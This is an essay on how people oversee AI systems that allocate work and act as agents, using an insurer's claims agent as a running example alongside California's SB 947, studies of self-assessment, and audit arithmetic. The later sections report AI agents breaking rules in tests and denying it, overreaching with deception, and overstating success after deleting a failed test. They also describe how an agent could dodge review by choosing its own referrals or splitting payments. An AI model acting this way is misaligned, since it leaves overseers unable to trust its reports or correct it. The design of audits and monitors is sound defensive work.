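In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, often called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to notify workers about software used in a wide range of employment decisions, including the assignment of work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* reports that his objections included the bill's "unfocused notification" requirements.

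A narrower successor, SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on July 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the full text. An employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on software must have a person corroborate the result, for example with personnel files or the employee's work. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the employee's data that the software used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

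SB 947 has no rule on assigning work, and legislators narrowed it through amendments. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they changed "worker" to "employee", removed "deactivation" from the main provisions, and dropped a worker's right to sue for damages. Drivers classified as independent contractors may therefore get little from the law.

Allocation could also undermine the protection that remains. Suppose a router sends one adjuster mostly difficult claims, the adjuster's error rate rises, and software recommends dismissing the adjuster. A manager could corroborate the recommendation by reviewing the adjuster's work and finding many errors. The manager would comply with the law without asking whether a colleague would have done better on the same claims.

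SB 947 leaves in place the California privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions, which do count assigning work to employees as a significant decision. From January 2027, larger businesses that replace human judgment with software for such decisions must notify employees beforehand and explain the software's logic on request. Employees can sometimes opt out, but not if the employer uses the software only to assign work or set pay and it works as intended without unlawful discrimination.

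SB 947 was one of nine AI bills that unions had pushed for. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven and vetoed two that concerned health care workers. One of the new laws keeps licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). That law protects a nurse's judgment about a patient, but it does not necessarily protect the nurse's say in which patients software assigns to them. U.S. senators introduced a No Robot Bosses Act in 2023 that would require human oversight of automated employment decisions, but Congress has not passed it.

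### Who chooses what the overseer sees?

An insurer could follow nearly all of these rules and still let software choose everything its overseer sees. In the earlier example, where the AI refers 100 of 1,000 claims, the insurer could appoint a well-trained overseer with the power to reverse any allocation and stop the system, as Articles 14 and 26 require for high-risk systems. If the overseer's screen showed only the referrals, the overseer would never see the roughly 50 claims that the AI settled wrongly.

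Claimants would expose some of those mistakes, because the GDPR lets them contest a refusal. But a claimant who was overpaid has no reason to complain, and one who was underpaid may not realize it.

The rules that guarantee human attention cover narrow areas, such as German mammograms, some biometric matches and closing a courier's account. For other high-risk systems, Article 26's duty to monitor might imply that someone should examine cases the machine settled alone, but it does not specify how many or who should pick them. Lawmakers could add these details without deciding whether people or machines allocate work better. They could require the insurer to show its overseer a random sample of settled claims every month, let the overseer open any other claim, and record who set the threshold.

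## Are people getting worse at judging what to hand over?

The power to reverse an allocation is of little use to a person who can't tell a good one from a bad one. In the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues, people delegated badly because they misjudged the hard pictures, and some researchers now worry that AI is making this kind of misjudgment worse. The worry combines three claims:

- People judge their own performance less accurately when they use an AI than when they work alone.
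- AI changes faster than people's beliefs about it, so people fall further behind.
- People's metaknowledge is declining over time.

The evidence on whether using AI makes people worse judges of themselves is mixed. People revise their beliefs about AI slowly, but that alone wouldn't make those beliefs more and more out of date. Almost no research has tested whether people's judgment declines over the long term.

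### Logic problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the law-school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They solved 13.0 on average, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI for an earlier study. But the ChatGPT users thought they had solved 16.5 on average, an overestimate of 3.5.

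In the paper's statistical model, AI users' tendency to overestimate their scores was about twice that of the norm group. This is the main evidence that AI makes people worse at judging themselves, but it is weak because the two groups came from different studies. They may have differed in other ways besides using AI, and they answered differently worded questions about their scores.

A second study, with 452 people, had its own group without AI and promised everyone money for an accurate estimate.

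| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AUROC of their confidence | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The two groups overestimated themselves by almost the same amount. Their confidence in individual answers was also an equally poor guide to which answers were right. Telling right answers from wrong ones is the ability that whoever decides what to hand over needs most.

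This comparison has problems too. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, but only five of the 250 with AI. The result also looks different if we count mistakes. People with AI thought they had made about three mistakes but had made nearly seven, while people without it thought they had made about six but had made ten. Relative to the number of mistakes they made, the AI users were further off. Still, the study clearly shows only that people in both groups were bad at judging their own performance.

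Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, also found no clear harm to self-assessment. In their experiment, 704 people practiced fractions with or without an AI and then took a test without one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their own scores.

Much of the law-school participants' misjudgment was about the AI. In the first study, they guessed afterwards that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, but it averaged 13.7. About 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the problem and accepting the answer. Someone who works like that could know their own ability perfectly and still overestimate their score. Telling people how accurate the AI is might help, although people in the image experiments knew its accuracy and still delegated badly.

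Knowing more about AI did not seem to keep participants from overestimating themselves. In both studies, those who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated themselves slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2, so differences in reported understanding account for about 4% of the variation in overestimates. Because participants rated their own understanding, a general tendency to overrate oneself would produce the same pattern.

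### Savings that don't arrive

People also misjudge how much time an AI will save. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with 2,691 people and small tasks such as adding 27 and 56. One group said they would prefer to use AI on 33% of the tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it on 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. The study compared different people, and a stated preference is not quite a forecast, so it can't show that any individual mispredicted their own behavior.

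The people who used the chatbot did not finish significantly faster than those who worked alone, and they reported slightly more mental effort. But they had chosen to use it, perhaps because they found the task harder. A second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI.

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
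| Working with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

People in this study accurately predicted how fast they would work alone, but not how fast they would work with AI. They expected AI to save 56 seconds, but it saved about 7.5, and even that could be due to chance. Writing prompts alone took 49 seconds, longer than people had expected the whole task to take. AI reduced mental effort, though by less than people expected, so using it for an easy sum is not necessarily irrational.

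The effort of writing a prompt matters less on longer jobs, but experienced programmers have made a similar mistake. In early 2025, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial that randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 16 open-source developers' own tasks. The developers expected AI to make them more than 20% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them time. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). On average, the developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

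### Keeping up with a changing AI

An insurance adjuster who forms an opinion of an AI on windshield claims may carry that opinion over to roof claims. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested this carryover with 240 people and a simulated AI whose accuracy was fixed for each of three tasks: correcting grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. If a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher.

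The paper contrasts this with a rational user, who would start afresh on each task. That standard seems too strict, because an AI that is good at one kind of work is often good at others. The slow learning within each task is more worrying. Participants revised their estimates of the AI in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, requires. These estimates also had more effect than people's confidence in themselves on whether they accepted the AI's answers.

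Even if people are slow to learn how accurate an AI is, the gap between their belief and the truth can level off. Suppose each update makes the AI four percentage points more accurate, and a person closes 30% of the gap before the next update. The gap just before each update settles at about nine points, or about three for someone who closes 60%. It keeps growing only if the AI improves faster and faster or people learn more and more slowly.

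If people's beliefs lag behind an improving AI, we would also expect them to underrate it, but the studies of logic problems and small tasks found that people overrated AI. As AI improves, the same belief can go from an overestimate to an underestimate. A current model would probably solve nearly all 20 logic problems, so someone who still expected it to solve about 18 would now be too pessimistic.

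METR's later work shows how hard it has become to check developers' beliefs about how much time AI saves them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results could be due to chance. They probably also understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Without a reliable measure of the time saved, we can't tell whether developers now estimate it better.

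These data suggest that developers have some sense of which tasks to give to AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. A person can therefore overestimate the average benefit of AI and still hand over tasks where it helps more than average, just as badly calibrated scores can still be useful for telling cases apart.

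In early 2026, 349 technical workers told METR (2026) that AI made them faster, by a median factor of three. METR doubts that such answers are accurate. It looked closely at seven people who, on two or more questions, reported at least a tenfold gain in the value of their work. It could see the output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

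The true benefit can also change quickly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, people used one of two Anthropic models to try to speed up a program. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot did not test people's estimates, but it shows how a change of model can make a good estimate out of date.

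### Is metaknowledge itself declining?

To show a long-term decline, researchers would need to give comparable people the same test of metaknowledge several years apart. The experiments above compare conditions at one time, so they can't show a trend. Reviews sometimes don't make this distinction clear. Žnidarič and colleagues, for example, write that heavy or unreflective AI use erodes self-monitoring and the calibration of confidence. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, agrees that AI can make people's judgments of themselves less accurate, but warns that the direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks.

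The closest thing to evidence of a decline is a third study by Yu, Cheng and colleagues, which covered a single session. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Those who had used AI were also less likely to think they would be faster alone. Practice with AI therefore made their beliefs less accurate, at least for a few minutes.

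A longer decline could happen if people lost skill without noticing. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-school students practiced math with unrestricted ChatGPT, did worse on a later exam without it, and did not realize they had done worse. Students' self-assessments can become less accurate even if their ability to reflect is unchanged, because their skill can fall while their estimate of it stays the same.

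*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) accepts that relying on AI can cause skills to decay, but suggests that basic cognitive abilities may be more resilient. It isn't clear whether metaknowledge is more like a skill or a basic ability. It can at least improve with help, as it did when estate agents saw charts explaining an AI's estimates. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, telling people how much they had relied on AI, and what that meant for their learning, roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer and raised their odds of answering correctly on the later test by about half.

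### How a better AI can lower output

People who misjudge an AI also misjudge how much effort to put in themselves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, a worker with limited time can put more effort into each project, which makes it more likely to succeed, or take on more projects. As the AI improves, the worker should gradually shift toward more projects. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort per project too far, and the lost effort can outweigh the AI's improvement.

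As a simplified example, suppose an adjuster checks claim decisions drafted by an AI. A careful check takes six minutes and catches every mistake, so the adjuster completes 10 claims an hour, all correct. A quick check takes five minutes and catches no mistakes, so the adjuster completes 12 claims an hour, but only those the AI got right are correct. The adjuster chooses whichever check they expect to produce more correct claims.

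| AI's accuracy | Adjuster's belief | Check chosen | Correct claims per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | Careful | 10 |
| 75% | 90% | Quick | 9 |
| 95% | 100% | Quick | 11.4 |
| 95% | 80% | Careful | 10 |

When the AI improves from 60% to 75%, output falls from ten correct claims an hour to nine, because the adjuster stops checking too soon. An adjuster who underrates the AI misses the possible gain but never does worse than before. In Qi and Wang's model, too, overrating the AI can turn an improvement into a loss, while underrating it only slows the gains. The example understates the danger because it counts only the time a wrong decision wastes, not the harm it could do to a claimant.

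This theory describes what could happen, but the paper does not measure how often it does. The theory assumes that people adjust their effort to their beliefs, which the experiment on carryover between tasks makes plausible. If the theory is right, a company should correct workers' beliefs about AI when it installs a better system. Qi and Wang also consider charging workers part of the cost of using AI, which would discourage them from using it too widely.

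### Two opposite conclusions

Even if humans allocate badly, they should hand allocation to a machine only if it does better on the same cases. The image-recognition AI met this condition. The case for letting language models allocate is much weaker, because routing by their confidence has added little accuracy and agents built on them are overconfident too. Koch points out that an overconfident person and an overconfident AI don't correct each other.

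Others would conclude the opposite, because if people can't judge the work, they can't check the allocator either. Letting a machine allocate then removes the last test of how well it allocates. While adjusters still allocate claims, they look at each one and might notice that the AI has started to misjudge brick houses.

This argument works only if checking an allocator takes the same ability as allocating. That is doubtful, because an allocator has to predict who will be right, while a checker can wait to find out. Suppose an AI normally gets 94% of the claims it settles right, and a faulty update lowers this to 88%. Auditors could detect the drop without knowing anything about their own limits. In a random sample of 200 settled claims, they would find about 12 mistakes before the update and about 24 after it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

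But they would need to know the correct answers. In the logic experiments, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones even after working through the problems, so an audit by such people would miss many of the AI's mistakes. An insurer can often find the correct answer by waiting for an engineer's report or a second leak, but nobody may ever establish whether a research plan was the best available. The argument for keeping people as allocators is therefore more persuasive for work whose results are hard to verify, though it still relies on people to catch faults in work they judge badly.

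Companies can also fail to get answers that are available to them. Qi and Wang cite a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because they check its decisions selectively and don't experiment. An insurer could make this mistake if it rechecked only the claims its adjusters found suspicious. Auditing randomly chosen claims would avoid it.

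An experiment could test the disputed premise. Researchers would first measure how well each of several hundred adjusters delegates claims. They would then give the AI a hidden fault, such as a tendency to underestimate damage to brick houses. Some adjusters would allocate the claims themselves, while others would leave allocation to software and audit a random sample of the results. The experiment would run once with later evidence about each claim and once without it.

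If the auditors found the fault at least as often as the adjusters who allocated claims, and poor delegators audited about as well as good ones, people could hand over allocation and still test it. If poor delegators audited badly but noticed the fault when allocating claims, handing over allocation would remove a safeguard. If they missed the fault in both roles, leaving allocation to them would not provide that safeguard, and the insurer would need a check that did not depend on their judgment.

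## Can people oversee agents that decide what people get to see?

Suppose an insurer replaces its routing software with an agent that handles whole claims. The agent books inspections, writes to claimants and makes payments. It refers an action to a supervisor when it judges that a person should decide. The supervisor learns about the agent mainly from those referrals, so the agent largely chooses the evidence the supervisor uses to judge it.

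Suppose an agent that handles claims takes 10,000 actions in a month, and 20 of them are serious errors, such as closing a valid claim. It refers 300 actions to its supervisor, including 12 of the errors. The supervisor corrects all 12 and may conclude that the agent is good at asking for help. But if the agent had made 100 serious errors and referred the same 12, the supervisor would have seen the same 300 actions. The supervisor can count the needless referrals (288 here) but can't tell from the referrals how many errors the agent failed to refer.

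An agent that judged its own limits better would make fewer errors without referring the case to a person. But routing cases by confidence has so far helped very little on tasks relevant to AI safety, so an insurer can't assume that few errors go unreferred.

### Two reasons an error goes unreferred

An agent may fail to refer an error to a person because it doesn't notice the error. It might misread a photograph of a brick wall, assign high confidence to the wrong answer and pay for plaster. More information or better training could reduce honest misjudgments like this.

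An agent may also have a reason to avoid review, even if it has no feelings. If training has rewarded finished tasks and a supervisor might stop a task, an agent that doesn't ask will finish more often. Letting the agent decide what to refer to the supervisor creates a conflict of interest, as if a builder chose which walls the inspector could examine.

The two are hard to tell apart from outside. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with rules. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to break the rules at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as permitted, which AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding. An insurer that asked its agent whether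 it had skipped any referrals would face the same difficulty.

Some cases look less innocent, such as the 44 in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 combined overreach with some form of deception. The catalog covers only known incidents, so it can't show how common such behavior is. Rates also differ widely between models. When the security firm Gray Swan tested models on ordinary tasks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

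In September 2026 Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. It found that the models had recklessly continued when they should have stopped, though none tried to hide what it did. The models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way favored continuing. This behavior falls somewhere between the two categories, because an agent that reasons this way may sincerely report that it saw no reason to ask.

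The distinction matters when an insurer chooses safeguards. If the agent merely misjudges some claims, its account of what it did is still useful. If it has a reason to avoid review, its explanations and summaries are suspect as well, and it may behave better whenever it can tell someone is checking. Since the insurer usually won't know which problem it has, at least some of its safeguards should work in both cases.

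### Losing the picture

Even if an agent refers the right actions to a person, that person may no longer know enough to deal with them. People who stop doing a job lose the understanding of the situation they need to take over again, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop effect.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* cites a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris in which participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Participants had varying amounts of control over the result, and those who kept more control lost less awareness of the situation. When the expert system failed, people who had been less aware took longer to make decisions without it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

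The effect can hide a problem until it is nearly too late. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice the failure. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the water. An agent handling a difficult claim could similarly smooth over one complaint after another and refer the case only when the claimant has hired a lawyer.

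Kaber and Endsley wanted to know how much of a job people need to keep. They had 30 students remove colored boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the center, with a computer helping in one of ten ways. In some ten-minute trials, the computer stopped helping three times without warning, and the student worked alone for a minute. In others, the researchers froze the screen and asked the student what was happening.

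The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the targets and the computer helped carry out their choices. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy. But they overlooked the most boxes when they did everything by hand, so simply leaving people all the work was not the answer. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* also notes that few studies had systematically tested how the degree of automation affects people, and that those studies had somewhat mixed results.

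These were short experiments with people who could see the whole screen. A supervisor who receives only referrals sees much less, which could make the loss of overview worse. On the other hand, a supervisor usually has time to read the file, while a pilot may have only seconds to react. For an insurer, being out of the loop might then mean 20 minutes of reading rather than a crash. But reading the file helps only with claims the supervisor knows about, and one file won't show that the agent has treated a whole class of claims differently since an update.

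Loss of overview is a separate problem from deskilling. An adjuster can keep every skill by working on practice claims and still have no idea what the agent did in the other 9,700 actions. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings about automated plants still apply to AI, and that AI adds new difficulties because people struggle to understand it and see its limitations.

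### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some of the best data on how people supervise agents. It divides the work of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its questions also increased faster with task complexity than people's interruptions did.

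Claude most often made these stops to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops sought approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic sees the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but accepts that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The fact that Claude asks more questions on harder tasks doesn't show that it asks about the actions that would have gone wrong.

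People's habits also changed with experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude ran without manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that users target their oversight better as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

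A later report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives this reading some support. It covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and Claude made about 80% of those on how to do it. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. People who know a subject can apparently hand over more of the work and still recover more often when it goes wrong. But Claude judged users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precisely they gave directions, so this is not an independent measure of who supervises well.

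The other reading is that people are overseeing less of what agents do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, so interrupting 9% of turns means roughly one interruption for every 110 actions, though this is a crude estimate that combines figures from two reports.

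People also seem to oversee agents least when the work is hardest to follow. Among companies that build their own products on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the method sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

People lose less oversight by giving up approvals if they weren't reading the requests anyway. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests. They may have been clicking without reading, or nearly all the requests may have been fine, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

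The rest of the data can't settle which reading is right either, because they cover interruptions but not the errors people missed. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have supervised differently from the start. Both readings could be partly true, since practice could make people quicker to catch visible problems but less likely to notice errors that have no obvious signs.

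To find out, researchers could recheck a random sample of actions that users had not approved individually, and calculate what share of the errors each user had caught. If experienced users caught a larger share than new ones, their oversight would be better targeted. If they caught a smaller share despite interrupting more, the worry about overview would be justified. The test should include fields other than programming, because a faulty program often fails visibly, while a wrongly closed insurance claim may stay closed without anyone noticing the error.

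### Auditing what the agent didn't refer

In the insurance example, eight serious errors remain among the 9,700 actions that the agent did not refer. The obvious remedy is to check some of those actions at random. If the auditor recognizes every error they see, then approximately:

*chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − share checked)^(errors left)*

| Share checked | Actions checked | Chance of finding at least one error | Errors found on average |
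|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 194 | 15% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 485 | 34% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 970 | 57% | 0.8 |
| 25% | 2,425 | 90% | 2 |

Catching rare errors with random checks takes a lot of reviewing. Checking 2% of the actions will usually find none of the eight errors. Checking about a quarter of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one, but would typically still miss six.

These checks are still useful because they give an unbiased estimate of how many errors the agent doesn't refer. Each error found in a 2% check stands for 50. In a single month the estimate will usually be zero, and occasionally 50 or more, but over many months its average will approach the true figure of eight. Referrals can't provide such an estimate, however many the supervisor reads, because the agent chose them.

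A single check that finds no errors is weak reassurance. If 150 errors had gone unreferred, a 2% check would still have about a 5% chance of finding none of them. But the same check would very likely reveal a disaster. If a faulty update left 200 serious errors unreferred, the auditor would find four on average and have a 98% chance of finding at least one.

Checks also give more useful estimates when an agent takes more actions. If an insurer's agent took 500,000 actions a month and made errors at the same rate, about 400 errors would go unreferred. A 2% check would find about eight of them, and the resulting estimate of the total would usually fall between 150 and 700. That is precise enough to detect a large change from one month to the next.

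An auditor can also find more errors with the same effort by checking risky actions more often. Suppose that payments over $5,000 make up 970 of the 9,700 unreferred actions and contain six of the eight errors. If the auditor spends 150 of the 194 checks on these payments and 44 on everything else, the chance of finding at least one error rises from 15% to about 64%. The estimate of total errors remains unbiased if the auditor counts each error found among the large payments as about 6.5 errors and each one found elsewhere as about 198. Without the 44 other checks, nobody would learn that the agent had started making mistakes on small payments.

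All this assumes that auditors recognize errors. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding one in a 2% check falls from 15% to about 8%, and the estimate will be about half the true figure. This makes it difficult to oversee agents more capable than their auditors, particularly since people are poor judges of their own answers. The insurer could measure the share of errors auditors catch by planting known errors among the audited actions. If auditors caught half of them, the insurer could double its estimate. That correction would be too small if the agent's real errors were harder to spot than the planted ones.

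The auditor also needs a complete log of the agent's actions, which the agent must not be able to edit, and has to draw the sample after the agent has acted. An agent that knew in advance which actions someone would check could be careful with only those. Incomplete records can ruin an audit even if nobody meant to hide anything. Anthropic's first search for the incidents in its security tests covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set, which contained the fourth incident.

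### Safeguards that catch more

Random checks catch few errors, so an insurer needs other safeguards. The simplest is a list of the kinds of decisions that always go to a person, however confident the agent is. The list might include payments over a certain amount, refusals of disability claims, and changes to the agent's own permissions.

Such a list can keep the number of approvals small. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the insurer's supervisor would have to approve 80 of the 10,000 actions. An agent that writes to claimants all day would probably take many more irreversible actions, so the insurer might require approval only for the most harmful ones.

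Separate software has to apply the list. If the agent decides which category an action belongs to, it could split a $6,000 payment into two of $3,000, perhaps without intending to avoid review. The list also can't catch errors that nobody thought to include.

Anthropic warns against rules that require a person to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the high approval rate makes it plausible. The argument is much weaker against requiring approval for only a short list of actions, because someone who gets a few requests a day has time to read them.

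A second safeguard is to have a separate allocator, instead of the agent, examine each action and choose which ones a person sees. The allocator could be another model or an ordinary program. This removes the direct conflict of interest, since the insurer can judge the allocator by the errors it catches and not by the tasks it finishes. Claude Code has a related feature called auto mode, in which a separate classifier blocks actions it considers dangerous. Anthropic found that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents it studied most closely. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

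A separate allocator adds more if its mistakes differ from the agent's. If it caught 60% of errors, as the insurer's agent does, and its misses were unrelated to the agent's, it would find about five of the eight unreferred errors. If both ran on the same model and misread brick walls in the same way, it might find none. An allocator that reads the agent's reasoning can also repeat the agent's mistakes. Anthropic found that one such monitor would have missed the most serious incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems under attack were simulated. The insurer's allocator should therefore look at the photographs and payment records as well as the agent's explanation of them.

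The insurer could also provide regular summaries of the work that nobody reviewed, which would give people back the overview that neither a list nor a separate allocator provides. The summaries might show how many claims of each kind the agent settled, how much it paid and what changed since the previous month. A supervisor who saw that inspections of brick houses had fallen by half would know where to look, even without seeing any individual error.

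The agent should not write these summaries itself, because it would then select the evidence a second time. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one example, an agent reported converting a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. Ordinary software can instead count claims and payments directly from the records. Its totals will show trends but can hide rare errors, since eight mistakes in 9,700 actions hardly change any average.

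People might also understand more of the task if they planned the work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 workers to write two professional briefs with an AI. For the first brief, some workers had to state their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. These workers produced better briefs than the others, and their advantage lasted into the second brief, when everyone used the ordinary interface. There was also evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later.

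Those workers found the AI less helpful and the task more demanding, so people might turn such a feature off if given the choice. Remembering the topic of a brief is also very different from noticing an agent's error in an unopened file. Still, the result fits the older experiments, in which people stayed more aware when they took an active part. An insurer could ask supervisors to set the agent's plan for each type of claim every week, which would take far less time than approving its actions.

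In the example, 300 referrals, 80 irreversible actions and 194 random checks come to at most 574 reviews, or less than 6% of the month's actions. At five minutes each, they would take about 48 hours. If the supervisor doesn't have that long, the insurer would do better to accept fewer referrals than to drop the random checks. The checks may seem dispensable because they usually find nothing, but without them the insurer couldn't find out how many more errors were getting through.
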